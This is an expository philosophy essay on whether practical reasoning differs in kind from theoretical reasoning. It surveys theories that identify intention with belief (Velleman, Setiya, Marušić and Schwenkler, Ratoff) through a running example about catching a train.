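# Does Practical Reasoning Differ in Kind from Theoretical Reasoning?

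## The question and the terms needed to ask it

People use practical reasoning to settle what to do and theoretical reasoning to settle what is the case. Philosophers have compared the two since Aristotle, and they still disagree about how fundamental the difference is. Some think that deciding to do something is a special way of forming a belief about one's own future, which would make practical reasoning a branch of theoretical reasoning. Others think that a decision is a different kind of thing from a belief, and that the reasoning behind it has its own logic or standards.

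Suppose Ana wants to be in Leeds by noon, and only the 9:10 train gets her there in time. A timetable program outputs "the 9:10 would get Ana there", given her destination and deadline. A friend who knows her concludes "Ana will take the 9:10". An adviser who has heard why the trip matters concludes "Ana ought to take the 9:10". Ana herself concludes "I'll take the 9:10". What, if anything, does her conclusion add to the other three?

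Ana's conclusion seems to add something to the program's output, since she could read the timetable while still wondering whether to go at all. She could also agree with the adviser and stay in bed. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to a conference paper. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. The friend's conclusion is harder to distinguish from Ana's. People sometimes expect to do things they don't intend, such as tripping over a step or mispronouncing a word, so a belief about what one will do is not automatically an intention. Much of the modern argument is about whether an intention is still a particular sort of belief, one with an unusual origin or an unusual effect on conduct.

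### The basic terms

In theoretical reasoning, a person settles what is, was or will be the case, on grounds that bear on its truth. In practical reasoning, an agent settles what to do. These definitions leave open whether practical reasoning is a form of theoretical reasoning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical reason and ethics* (1998) draws a simpler contrast between reasoning that guides action and reasoning that guides thinking. This is useful, but it makes an adviser's reasoning hard to classify, since it guides someone else's action. Wallace and Kiesewetter distinguish two senses in which deliberation is practical, namely that it is about action and that it directly moves the person who deliberates. The adviser's reasoning is practical only in the first sense, because Ana is the one who acts. If being about action were enough to make reasoning practical, the question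 of whether it differs in kind from theoretical reasoning would be trivial, because people can study actions theoretically, just as they study tides.

Wallace and Kiesewetter think it is better to distinguish theoretical from practical reasoning by the kind of reasons each weighs than to say that one is about facts and the other about "oughts". Evidence makes a proposition more likely to be true, while reasons for action make an act worth doing. Both kinds of reasoning involve an "ought", since someone weighing evidence is working out what she ought to believe. If that is right, norms alone do not set practical reasoning apart.

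A means-end fact is a fact about which action would bring about a given result or is needed for it. Ana's case contains two, that the 9:10 would get her to Leeds by noon and that nothing else would. Neither depends on what anyone wants. A rival who hoped to keep her out of Leeds could use the same facts by making her miss the 9:10.

Desire is the state of wanting something, including wanting to do what one dreads. Ana may have no appetite for the meeting in Leeds and still want to go because she promised. She can also want to stay in bed, and she makes no mistake in having both desires. Intention is being settled on doing something, not merely wanting or expecting to do it. Once Ana intends to take the 9:10 train, she stops asking whether to go and starts asking how to reach the station, and she turns down a phone call at ten. On Michael Bratman's planning theory, this role in further planning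 is the mark of intention. The word also covers more than plans for later. Ana can intend on Monday to travel on Tuesday, buy a ticket with the intention of travelling, and then board the train intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task for a theory of intention is to explain what unites these three uses.

Belief and intention also seem to differ in direction of fit. A belief should be changed to match the world, while the world should be changed to match an intention. If the friend believes that Ana is on the train when she is at home, he should change his mind. If Ana intends to be on the train but is still at home at half past eight, nothing is wrong with her intention, but she needs to get moving. Wallace and Kiesewetter relay a comparison of intention to an architect's blueprint and belief to a sketch of a finished building.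 Desires have the same direction of fit as intentions, so direction of fit may distinguish Ana's conclusion from her friend's, but it won't distinguish being settled on going from merely wanting to go.

The metaphor needs care, because intentions do yield to certain facts. At 9:15, with the train gone, Ana should drop her intention, even though at 8:30 the fact that she had not yet boarded gave her no reason to. A single state might also have both directions of fit. A belief that tends to make itself true would describe the future and also help to produce it, and David Velleman takes an intention to be roughly that. Frost (2012) goes further and calls direction of fit "a hopeless idea", arguing that the intuitions of symmetry behind it are misguided. The safest course is to use the phrase "direction of fit" as a name for an apparent difference between Ana and her friend, which a belief theory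 of intention must explain or explain away.

### Four ways the two might differ

"Practical reasoning differs in kind" could mean several things, and a philosopher can accept one of them without the rest.

It could be a claim about the state in which the reasoning ends. The friend ends with a belief, and Ana seems to end with an intention, but Wallace and Kiesewetter set out three accounts of where she ends. Joseph Raz holds that reasoning yields only beliefs, so Ana's reasoning is over once she sees that she ought to take the 9:10. She still has to settle what she is going to do, but more reasoning won't settle it. John Broome counts the intention itself as the conclusion. Jonathan Dancy thinks that reasoning can conclude in the action, which would be Ana's boarding the train. If Raz is right, Ana and the adviser draw the same conclusion, and whatever she adds to it comes from some capacity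 other than reasoning. All these writers can agree that a rational person has some capacity to bring her intentions into line with her judgments, but they disagree about whether using it counts as reasoning.

The difference might instead lie in the norms. The friend's belief is a good one if his evidence is good, for example that Ana has bought a ticket and rarely breaks a plan. Ana's reason to go is that people are waiting for her in Leeds, not that she rarely breaks a plan. Donald Davidson regarded this mismatch between reasons for intending and reasons for believing as the strongest argument against identifying intention with belief. Other norms concern whether a person's attitudes are consistent with each other. Means-end coherence requires a person to intend what she believes she must intend to reach an intended end, or else give up the end. Ana violates it if she intends to be in Leeds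 by noon, sees that she must therefore intend to take the 9:10, and does not form that intention. Belief closure is a similar-looking requirement on belief. It requires, roughly, that a person believe what she sees to follow from her beliefs or give one of them up. Whether Ana's incoherence is fundamentally a failure of belief closure is one of the main points in dispute.

Practical and theoretical reasoning may also differ in how the premises relate to the conclusion. The friend could argue: Ana will be in Leeds by noon; she will be there only if she takes the 9:10; so she will take the 9:10. The premises guarantee the truth of the conclusion. Ana could use nearly the same words, with "I" in place of her name. She may be making the same inference, or her first premise may state an aim rather than a forecast, with taking the train as a step towards it. Elizabeth Anscombe held that reasoning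 towards an action differs in form from reasoning for the truth of a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* surveys the work of Candace Vogler, who develops this idea by starting from the structure of actions. Chopping nuts is rational as a step in making a salad but irrational once the salad is finished, and one can see that without looking for a false belief or a bad deduction. Vogler's position is compatible with a range of views about what intentions are, so it makes sense to separate the form of the inference from the state it ends in.

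Finally, practical reasoning might require a particular point of view. Anyone can conclude that Ana will take the 9:10, while only Ana can settle the matter by concluding "I'll take the 9:10". This needs more care than it usually gets, because nobody else can form Ana's beliefs for her either, and Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that theoretical reasoning too has a first-personal side: the believer commits herself to a view of the world and doesn't just observe her own opinions. So the claim has to concern what Ana thinks as well as who does the thinking. When she and her friend both believe that it is raining, they can believe exactly the same thing. Whether "I'll take the 9:10" has a content that her friend could share is much less clear. (The point of view need not be solitary, since people also reason together about what *we* are going to do.)

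### Aristotle and Hume

In *On the Motion of Animals*, a short zoological treatise, Aristotle asks why thought sometimes leads to action and sometimes doesn't. He compares acting with drawing an inference. In science, a person who grasps two premises thereby grasps the conclusion; in conduct, the premises "result in a conclusion which is an action". One of his examples runs: I need a covering, a coat is a covering, so I need a coat; what I need I ought to make; I make a coat. One premise concerns the good and the other the possible. In Ana's case, the premises are that it would be good to be in Leeds by noon and that the 9:10 will get her there, and the conclusion is her boarding the train immediately. Later writers called this the practical syllogism and usually took it as a model of deliberation. Aristotle never used the phrase, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's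 *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025) he meant an analogy for what triggers movement in any animal, though other scholars read him differently. His example of thirst fits the analogy well: appetite supplies "I want to drink", the senses supply "this is drink", and the creature drinks without deliberating. The *Nicomachean Ethics* bears more directly on human choice. Aristotle writes there that intellect moves nothing by itself and that only intellect that aims at an end does; the good state of this kind of intellect is truth in agreement with right desire. He thus ties practical thought to both truth and desire, while later theories tend to drop one or the other.

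David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739, kept the dependence on desire but concluded that the impulse to act comes from passion and reason only directs it. He argued that reason works out abstract relations, as when a merchant adds up an account, and discovers causes and effects. The merchant cares about the sum only because it tells him what will pay his debt, and a person who is indifferent both to a cause and to its effect has no reason to care about their connection. Nor can reason oppose a passion, since a passion does not represent anything and so cannot be false. A passion counts as unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, and even then the fault strictly lies in the belief. On this account, the timetable moves Ana because she wants to be in Leeds, all her reasoning is theoretical, and whatever her conclusion adds lies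 outside reason. (Someone who identifies intentions with beliefs may also say that all reasoning is theoretical, but for nearly the opposite reason, that what Ana adds is itself a belief.) Hume makes a good case that means-end facts alone are not enough to move someone to act, but it is less clear that desire is all one has to add. Ana could want to be in Leeds, know about the 9:10, and dither until it left. If she still held on to her end, most people would find her irrational, and the rule she broke looks like a norm for action. As Wallace and Kiesewetter observe, that rule is hard to fit into a view without objective norms, and the historical Hume may have been ready to give it up.

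### The range of positions

Current answers fall into four groups, which differ over what Ana's conclusion is and how much of her reasoning can be reduced to reasoning about what is the case.

| Position | What "I'll take the 9:10" expresses | How far practical reasoning reduces to theoretical | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reduction to belief | A belief that she will take it, which helps to bring the act about | Entirely: it is a kind of theoretical reasoning | David Velleman |
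| Reduction of means-end norms only | A state that involves believing she will take it | In part: means-end coherence comes from requirements on belief | Kieran Setiya |
| Intention as belief, reached by a different form of reasoning | A belief, or a kind of knowledge, about what she will do | Not at all: reasoning towards action has its own form | Elizabeth Anscombe, on one reading |
| Intention as a separate state | A plan, with or without the belief that she will carry it out | Not at all: the norms belong to planning | Michael Bratman |

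Two labels in this literature are easy to confuse. Cognitivism about intention is the view that intending to act involves believing that one will (the weak form) or is such a belief (the strong form). Cognitivism about practical reason is the view that some or all norms of practical reasoning are fundamentally norms for belief. Bratman coined the second label for Velleman's combined claims that intention is a kind of belief and that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning. One can accept cognitivism about intention and reject cognitivism about practical reason, which is the position in the third row of the table.

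"Reduction to belief" can also suggest that intending to act is just believing some proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention, probably no philosopher holds that view. Even the strong view adds conditions, for instance about how the belief guides what the person does, and those conditions have to distinguish Ana's decision from her expectation that she'll trip on the platform.

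Some views don't fit the table. Davidson came to think of an intention as an unconditional judgment that the act is desirable, which brings Ana closer to the adviser than to the friend. His critics reply that people choose between options they judge to be equally good, and that they also act against their unconditional judgments. Michael Thompson denies that intending is a mental state. On his account, once Ana has decided, she is already on her way to taking the 9:10, even if all she has done so far is set an alarm.

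## Theories on which an intention is a belief

A player may predict that she will lose a match, or she may decide to throw it. Hieronymi (2026) observes in *Prediction and Decision* that she ends up with in some sense the same view of her future either way, namely that she will lose. Theories on which an intention is a belief hold that she believes she will lose in both cases, so they must explain why her belief is an intention only when she decides to throw the match. Philosophers have variously attributed the difference to a motive that the belief engages, the belief's own power to motivate, the reasoning behind it, or what it represents. These accounts differ in how much of practical reasoning they reduce to theoretical reasoning.

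### Expectations that make themselves true

David Velleman set out his theory in *Practical Reflection* (1989) and revised it in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2000). Bratman (1999) explains in *Cognitivism about Practical Reason* that Velleman starts from the special way in which people know what they are doing. When Ana walks to the station, she usually knows that she is walking there and roughly why. She doesn't have to watch herself and infer her motives, as a stranger would. Velleman holds that this knowledge helps produce the action, rather than merely registering an action already under way.

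On Velleman's early view, people want to know and understand what they are doing. Suppose Ana comes to expect that she'll take the 9:10 train to Leeds. If she takes it, she will understand what she is doing, and if she stays in bed, her own conduct will puzzle her. Her desire to understand herself therefore gives her a motive to take the train, in addition to her wish to be in Leeds, and so the expectation tends to make itself true. Because Ana wants to take the train, she forms this expectation, aware that forming it will help bring that about. An intention, for Velleman, is an expectation of this kind. It tends to fulfil itself, the agent forms it out of a desire for its fulfilment, and it represents itself as having both features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention, he later replaced the desire for self-knowledge with an aim that operates below the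 level of the person's own desires.

On Velleman's view, practical reasoning is working out what to expect of oneself, and its conclusion is a belief. But this reasoning requires a desire or aim to understand oneself. Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, points out that Velleman also lets a desire to do something give a person a reason to do it that isn't evidence that she will. So although the view usually counts as a full reduction of practical reasoning to theoretical reasoning, it reduces the reasoning and its conclusion but not all of the inputs.

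There is an obvious worry about reasoning one's way to a belief about what one will do. Beliefs should follow the evidence, and if the evidence already shows what Ana will do, she seems to have nothing left to decide. Velleman answers with what he calls epistemic freedom. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, a set of lecture notes, explains that with self-fulfilling propositions, a person can be in a position to affirm any one of several that contradict each other, and be right whichever she affirms. Suppose Ana reliably does what she has settled on expecting. Her evidence then supports two conditionals:

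- If I come to expect that I'll take the 9:10, I'll take it.
- If I come to expect that I'll stay in bed, I'll stay in bed.

The conditionals are consistent, even though Ana can't do both things. While she is deciding, she may therefore adopt either expectation (but not both) without going against her evidence, because either would be true once she had adopted it. Her friend doesn't have this freedom, since what he privately expects makes no difference to whether she goes.

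This freedom doesn't require an open future. Earlier causes might already determine that Ana will take the train, as long as they do so by leading her to expect it. Silverstein (2010), in *The Standards of Practical Reasoning*, says one attraction of Velleman's approach is that it promises to explain why the future feels open to people who are deliberating, even if they accept determinism. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Joyce and Levi use the same idea mainly to account for which options are rationally available to an agent, not to explain how deliberation feels.

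Epistemic freedom permits Ana to expect either act, but it doesn't help her choose between them. On Velleman's theory, she should favour the act she would understand better, given what she knows about herself and what she wants. This looks like the weakest point of the reduction. If Ana knows she is lazy, she may find it easier to understand staying in bed, but it hardly follows that she has more reason to stay there. Velleman could reply that she would also have to make sense of letting down the people in Leeds. That may give the right answer in her case, but how intelligible an act is still seems to be a different question from how worthwhile it is, and his theory requires the more intelligible act to be the more worthwhile one.

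### A belief that also motivates

In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Kieran Setiya keeps the connection between acting and knowing what one is doing, but drops the desire for self-knowledge. He starts from the claim that whenever someone acts intentionally, there is something she is doing intentionally and believes she is doing, and he asks why. The common idea that people act on what they judge to be good doesn't explain this, because Ana could judge it good to take the train without believing that she was doing anything at all.

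On Setiya's theory, acting for a reason involves a belief about what one's reason is. When Ana boards the train because people are waiting for her in Leeds, she believes that she is boarding it because she believes they are waiting, and this belief about why she is boarding helps cause her to board. Setiya calls it a "desire-like belief". Holmen (2011), in *Ethics and the Nature of Action*, describes the theory as reducing intentional action to behaviour that a suitable intention causes and sustains, and reducing that intention to a desire-like belief. Ana's belief is about the psychological explanation of her action, and she need not think that her reason is a good one. Setiya considers this an advantage of the theory, because people sometimes pursue things that they consider worthless or even bad.

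Setiya reduces means-end coherence to norms for belief, but this reduction doesn't extend to practical reason as a whole. On his view, a disposition of practical thought is good just when it is good as a trait of character. Whether a person should let self-interest outweigh everything else, for example, depends on whether doing so belongs to good character, which is a question for ethics. So although Ana's conclusion is a belief, how well she reasoned to it isn't determined by how well she followed her evidence.

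Silverstein has two doubts about this. The simpler one is that beliefs don't normally cause what they represent, so we need an explanation of why this one does, and calling it desire-like only restates the puzzle. Setiya replies that such beliefs are a distinctive kind of psychological state, and that once we recognise them, we no longer need to posit Velleman's desire for self-knowledge. Silverstein thinks this names the puzzle without solving it. He seems right that Velleman can explain why the belief causes what it represents and Setiya can't, although a general desire to do what one expects raises its own problems when the expectation is unwelcome.

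His other doubt, which matters more for comparing practical with theoretical reasoning, is about timing. The belief that one is *hereby* boarding a train presupposes that one is already boarding it. Ana, lying in bed and wondering whether to go, has no such belief yet. Her reasoning comes before the action, and it could still consist of judgments about what is good, whatever goes on in her mind once she acts. Setiya also has an account of intention for the future, on which the intention represents itself as the cause of what one is going to do. This covers the decision Ana reaches in bed, but it leaves open what kind of reasoning leads her to it.

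### Truths worth creating

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold that an intention is a belief and differs from other beliefs only in the reasoning behind it. A student who thinks "I am going to fail this exam" may think so because she hasn't studied, or she may mean to fail in order to impress someone she likes. She has the same belief in both cases, but only in the second is it an intention. Even the same consideration can lead to either kind of belief. She might conclude that she will fail because she takes the exam's difficulty to make failure likely, or she might fail deliberately, to prove a point, because she takes its difficulty to make failure worthwhile. One can tell the cases apart by whether the question "Why are you going to fail?" calls for evidence or for a purpose.

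Marušić and Schwenkler argue that a belief can rest on the worth of what one believes, even though belief aims at truth. They borrow Velleman's distinction between accepting something so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth. Both are commitments to its being true. If Ana decides to take the 9:10 and then doesn't, she was wrong about what she would do, just as her friend was. But only someone who is trying to reflect the truth has to go by evidence about what will happen anyway. Ana is trying to create a truth, so she can go by whether it is worth creating. Taking the train, rather than believing that she'll take it, has to look worthwhile. An offer of £100 to believe it would not be a reason of the relevant kind, since it wouldn't count in favour of the journey.

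Evidence of difficulty also affects intentions and predictions differently. If the friend learns that Ana sleeps through alarms, he should become less confident that she'll catch the train. Ana can respond to the same fact by setting a second alarm. She might instead decide the trip isn't worth the trouble, but she would still be reasoning about what to do.

This theory reduces only the state of intention to belief. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that practical reasoning has its own means-end form, and they agree with Bratman that its norms don't derive from norms for belief. Bratman could accept everything they say about Ana's state of mind and call that state a plan. They concede that their view may differ only verbally from his, but they say this is because he is closer to cognitivism than he admits. Bratman thinks that a person's intentions have to be consistent with her beliefs. Marušić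 and Schwenkler argue that a person can rationally imagine rain while believing that the sun is out, because imagination isn't held to a standard of truth, and so if intentions have to fit with beliefs, they must be held to that standard too. This inference is too quick, because a promise should also fit with what the promiser believes she can do, and nobody concludes from this that promising is a way of believing. Their case depends more on how people state their intentions and plan around them.

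Philip Clark raised a different objection in 2020. A woman might conclude, for what she takes to be good reasons, that she is going to break off an affair, yet not be committed to it and do nothing when the moment comes. Clark thinks she had the practical belief but never had the intention. He proposes that an intention is instead a state of *being going to* do something, which requires the belief much as being a planet requires a star. Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, replies that the woman didn't really believe it either, or believed it only weakly. If she had been convinced that the affair was ending, she wouldn't have bought expensive tickets for a weekend away with her lover. He adds that Clark's own proposal is too demanding, since someone can fully intend to drive to the beach when he isn't going to go there because, unknown to him, the only bridge has been closed for months.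 The reply about the affair is plausible, but it makes the strength of a belief depend partly on readiness to act on it, and the claim that intentions are beliefs becomes less surprising as more of that readiness is built into belief.

### Reducing desire as well

Ratoff tries to reduce intentions and desires to cognitive states, practical reasoning to theoretical reasoning, and practical norms to norms for belief. He calls this radical cognitivism. Its main attraction is that it would explain conduct with one kind of mental state and one set of norms. On this view, someone deciding what to do is trying to predict what she will do from the evidence available to her.

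On this theory, Ana considers the outcomes she could bring about, and she has a lifetime of evidence about which outcomes she and other people pursue for their own sake. Suppose that keeping her word is one of them. She predicts that she will keep it this time, and this prediction is her intention of the end. She then asks what would most likely cause her to keep it. The best explanation would be that she gets to Leeds by noon, and the best explanation of that would be that she takes the 9:10. She continues backwards in this way, through her leaving the house, until she reaches unconscious predictions of how her muscles are about to contract, which cause the contractions. Means-end reasoning is thus a search for the best explanation of something that hasn't happened yet. Ratoff compares it to perception as many cognitive scientists understand it, in which the brain works backwards from sensory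 input to its causes.

This first version counts too many predictions as intentions. If a scientist is making Ana's arm twitch by stimulating the muscles, and Ana sees another jolt coming, she predicts the twitch without intending it. Ratoff therefore requires the muscle prediction to represent *itself* as the cause of the movement. Ana's prediction doesn't, because she knows that the scientist will cause the twitch. But this requirement isn't enough for intentions in general, as Bratman's example of a pessimistic actor shows. The actor believes that he'll stumble over his lines because of this very belief, since it makes him worry, but he doesn't intend to stumble.

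According to Ratoff, the actor is under no pressure to work out *how* to stumble, because his worry will make him stumble. Someone who intends to tell a joke, however, has to think about how to tell it. Ratoff includes this pressure in what the belief represents. On Ratoff's definition, apart from the special case of muscle commands, to intend to do something is to believe that one will do it intentionally as a result of this very belief putting one under rational pressure to do it intentionally. The pressure is supposed to come from norms for belief alone. If Ana believes that she will catch the train by planning how to, and that she'll manage this only if she starts planning now, then she can't coherently keep those beliefs without planning.

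On this theory, a reason for action is a restricted kind of evidence. Ana may have learned from experience that she offends her hosts, but this gives her no reason to offend them. Only evidence that she will do something as an end, or as a means to one, can be a reason to do it. The evidence must also help to bring the action about in the right way. Ratoff leaves the full defence of this claim to another paper, so the 2023 article supports his account of intention and planning better than the reduction of practical norms.

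### Belief without prior evidence

H. P. Grice complained in 1971 that if intending involves believing, deciding becomes "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Ana would believe that she will be on the train because she wants to be, and we normally criticise people for forming beliefs that way. Rae Langton's 2004 paper on the subject is called "Intention as Faith", which fits the worry, because believing something without enough evidence seems to be an act of faith even if the belief turns out to be true. Sarah Paul made the charge of wishful thinking against Setiya in 2009. Grice and Paul both think that a person knows what she will do by inference. Ana decides to take the train, notes that she usually does what she decides and that nothing is likely to stop her, and concludes that she'll take it. On this account her decision can't be the belief, because the belief comes after it.

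Velleman agrees that people form intentions without sufficient *prior* evidence, but he can reply by appealing to epistemic freedom. Wishful thinking is a bad way to form beliefs because wanting sunshine does nothing to produce it. Ana's wanting to take the train, by contrast, leads her to expect that she will, and the expectation helps to get her onto it. As long as this works reliably, most of the beliefs she forms this way will be true, and she has years of evidence that it does work. Before she makes up her mind, the evidence doesn't favour either expectation, but as soon as she forms one, the evidence supports it. Grice's charge is therefore much weaker against people who do what they decide to do, though it still applies fully to the person who resolves every January to go running before work. The conditionals are false in his case, so he isn't free to expect whatever he likes, and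 he needs to consult his record, as Paul says.

Another reply is that Ana believes only that she is on her way to taking the 9:10, in a thin sense that can be true even if she never takes it. If intending to take the train is enough for being on her way, the belief makes itself true at once and she needs no evidence for it. The Stanford entry doubts that intending is always enough, and notes that this reply risks making practical knowledge uninteresting. The people in Leeds want to know whether Ana will arrive, and she normally thinks she can tell them.

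Marušić and Schwenkler reject the demand for evidence. In their example, Daniel has been invited to a wedding, and a friend who hopes to share a hotel room asks whether he'll be there. Before answering, he thinks about the cost, whether he has an obligation to go, and whether he would enjoy it, but not about his record of attending weddings. Paul would say that he first decides and then infers that he will go. Marušić and Schwenkler say that there is only one step, since in settling whether to go he settles whether he will. They prefer this account because it is simpler, and they acknowledge that its simplicity doesn't prove it. They also deny that they are licensing leaps of faith. On their view, Daniel's belief won't come true just because he holds it, but he has committed himself to making it true.

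They go further and claim that when an act is up to the agent, evidence about whether she'll do it must be inconclusive for her. This is harder to accept. Ana's friend has excellent evidence that Ana will take the train, and Ana could look at the same evidence. Marušić and Schwenkler think that if she used it to settle whether she'll take the train, she would be guilty of what Sartre called bad faith. Perhaps she would, but that is a criticism of her as an agent. It doesn't show that the evidence is weak, or that a belief she forms without consulting it is justified.

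Ratoff doesn't need a special licence, since he thinks that people form intentions on evidence alone. But evidence seems to be the wrong guide. On his account, when Ana thinks of the people waiting in Leeds, that counts as a reason because her past shows that she tends not to leave people waiting. Someone who has always left people waiting may now want to change, but most of her evidence about herself suggests that she won't. Ratoff also counts evidence about other people's conduct, which helps a little, though it seems odd that her reason to be considerate should depend on how considerate people have generally been.

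Ties cause Ratoff more trouble. Suppose two equally fast trains leave for Leeds at 9:10 from adjacent platforms, and Ana has no more evidence that she'll take one than that she'll take the other. The norms for belief require her to suspend judgment, so her reasoning should stop there and she should miss both, although any sensible person would just pick one. Ratoff's provisional answer is that such ties never occur, because some asymmetry will always make one act seem more likely to the agent. But it is hard to see why there must be an asymmetry between two identical tins on a supermarket shelf. Velleman has a better answer available, since epistemic freedom allows Ana to expect either and be right, without waiting for the evidence to favour one.

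### What one intends and what one merely foresees

Petra decides to fly to Paris and knows that the flight will contribute to global warming. She believes that she'll fly and that she'll pollute, but she intends only to fly. Bratman has argued that if intentions are beliefs, it is hard to say how her intention to fly differs from her mere belief that she'll pollute.

Velleman's theory has a version of this problem that Bratman calls the problem of promiscuity. If people have a general motive to do what they expect to do, it should apply to every expectation. If Ana expects to mispronounce a name at the meeting, her desire for self-knowledge should push her towards mispronouncing it, just as it pushes her towards the train. Velleman's definition doesn't count this expectation as an intention, because she didn't form it out of a desire for its fulfilment, and it excludes the pessimistic actor's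 case for the same reason. But the theory still implies that people have some motive to fulfil even their most unwelcome predictions about themselves, and nothing in ordinary experience suggests that they do, except perhaps in people like the actor. Setiya can avoid this implication by saying that Ana's belief about the name isn't desire-like, but that reply depends entirely on a term he leaves unexplained.

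Marušić and Schwenkler hold that the two beliefs differ in their grounds. Petra bases her belief that she'll fly on how worthwhile flying seems, and her belief that she'll pollute on evidence that planes pollute. The objector can reply that Petra took the pollution into account when she was deciding. If she had thought that her flight alone would cause an environmental disaster, she would have stayed at home. So she seems to have accepted both the flight and the pollution in a single piece of practical reasoning. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that practical reasoning orders means and ends, and that the pollution has no place in that order. Petra will both buy a ticket and pollute because she is flying to Paris, but "because" has a different sense in each case, since buying the ticket is a means to flying and the pollution is only an effect of it.

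This seems to get the cases right. If the airline's website crashes, Petra will look for another way to buy a ticket, but if the plane turns out to be unusually clean, she won't look for another way to pollute. Bratman would distinguish intention from foresight in the same way. The distinction comes from how practical reasoning is organised, and Marušić and Schwenkler can use it because they don't try to reduce practical reasoning to anything else.

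Ratoff thinks that an intention and a belief about a foreseen side effect both rest on evidence, so he has to distinguish them by what they represent. In his example, a guest tells a risqué joke to amuse a party, knowing that it will offend the prudish host. The guest believes that he'll tell the joke, and that this very belief will bring this about by prompting him to plan how. He also believes that he'll offend the host, but not that this belief will bring the offense about, since the joke will offend the host without any further planning. So only the belief about telling the joke fits the definition of an intention.

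Theories that identify an intention by what a belief represents face a problem, because one can come to believe almost anything on someone else's word. Ratoff considers a seer, known to be reliable, who tells you that you will intentionally kill your father, and that the belief you are about to form on hearing this will lead you to do it by pressing you to plan the killing. If you believe the seer, you seem to meet every condition for intending to kill your father, though you have only accepted a prophecy. Ratoff replies that you couldn't rationally believe it. You know from long experience that you do things only as ends or as means to ends. Neither you nor anyone else would kill your father as an end. And you haven't inferred that you will kill him as a means to some other end you expect to pursue, since you have only the seer's word for it. So you can rationally believe, at most, that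 you will kill him as a result of some other belief you will form later, which is foresight rather than intention.

This works because the act is strange to do for its own sake. Suppose the seer instead tells Ana that she will walk by the canal this evening, purely for pleasure, as a result of the belief she is now forming. Ana often walks there for pleasure, so her past gives her no reason for doubt. If she believes the seer, she satisfies Ratoff's definition, and since she hasn't inferred the walk as a means to anything, he has to classify her belief as an intention to walk for its own sake. Yet she may not have considered whether she feels like a walk. Ratoff could accept that prophecies sometimes produce intentions. Or he could add that an intention must come from weighing the reasons for the act, but that would bring back the kind of reasoning he set out to reduce.

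## Evidence from how people state their intentions

If a friend asks Ana about her plans for tomorrow, she is likely to say "I'm going to take the 9:10". She could say "I intend to take the 9:10", but that would sound a little guarded. Elizabeth Anscombe points out at the start of *Intention* (1957) that people very often express an intention by saying "I am going to do such-and-such", and that they use the same form to make predictions, as when a student says "I am going to fail this exam". Philosophers who think that intending involves believing have treated this overlap as important evidence. In *Why Cognitivism?* (2018), which criticizes their case, Yair Levy quotes Kieran Setiya as calling it the most powerful argument for their view.

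### The case for a single state

Marušić and Schwenkler begin with assertion, which many philosophers regard as the outward expression of belief. If asserting "I'm going to take the 9:10" is the usual way to express an intention as well as a belief, then intention and belief are expressed in the same way, and they take this as evidence that the two are a single state. They find a parallel in how people hedge. Someone who says "I believe it's raining" conveys that he isn't quite sure, since otherwise he would just say "It's raining". Likewise, someone who says "I intend to go to Peter's party" conveys something weaker than "I'll go to Peter's party".

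Marušić and Schwenkler's next piece of evidence is how people answer questions about their own future. When Daniel's friend asked whether he would be at the wedding, Daniel thought about whether to go. Following Richard Moran, they call the question of whether he will go *transparent* to the question of whether to go. This ought to be puzzling, because the fun of a wedding doesn't look like evidence about who will be there. Daniel seems to be answering one question with considerations that bear on another. The puzzle disappears if his decision to go is already a belief that he will go.

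People also plan on the assumption that they will do what they intend. If Petra intends to be in Paris in February, she arranges to meet friends there that month rather than in New York. Merely wanting to be in Paris wouldn't commit her to this, so in this respect intentions resemble beliefs more than desires.

Marušić and Schwenkler make an inference to the best explanation from this evidence, and they accept that other explanations are possible. Intention might have a belief as one of its parts, or rationality might require people to believe that they'll do what they intend, or people might infer what they will do from what they have decided. But each of these needs a further assumption about how two states are connected, which Marušić and Schwenkler avoid by treating the intention and the belief as a single state. How strongly this simplicity supports their view depends on whether the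 rival explanations assume anything that we don't already have to accept for other reasons. They may need little more than the ordinary rules of conversation, at least to explain the evidence from speech.

### Saying something and implying it

One can resist the argument from expression by denying that Ana asserts anything. Levy points out that some sentences that look like reports of a state of mind, such as "I'm afraid of spiders", may instead express it directly, as a wince expresses pain. That would explain why speakers need no evidence for such remarks and why listeners rarely challenge them. Perhaps "I'm going to take the 9:10" expresses an intention in the same way. Levy claims only that the argument takes the opposite for granted. He adds that people also use this form of words to express hope, as when an unprepared student tells himself "I'm going to pass the exam".

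The comparison with fear doesn't look very close. "I'm afraid of spiders" is about the speaker's own mind, and she is hard to contradict about that. Ana's remark is about a train journey, so if the line is closed, her friend can tell her "No, you're not". Anscombe makes a similar point: someone who says "I'm just going to get up" and then stays in bed can't defend himself by saying that he wasn't talking about the future. It is also hard to see how the remark could comfort the student unless he half manages to believe it.

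Donald Davidson's reply is simpler, and it allows Ana's remark to be an assertion. He wrote in 1978 that when a man sincerely says he will do something, "it may be the saying, not the intention, that implies belief". Listeners expect people to believe what they assert, whatever the subject. So when Ana says that she is going to take the 9:10, her friend can conclude that she believes it, even if intentions are nothing like beliefs.

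Marušić and Schwenkler object that this leaves it unclear how anyone could express an intention, since every attempt would express a related belief instead. But according to John McDowell's *What is the content of an intention in action?* (2010), Davidson thought that the proper expression of an intention is a verdict that the act is all-out desirable. McDowell himself thinks that someone who is acting expresses her intention by stating what she is doing. If ordinary speech is the guide, McDowell's view is better, because people asked about their plans don't answer with verdicts.

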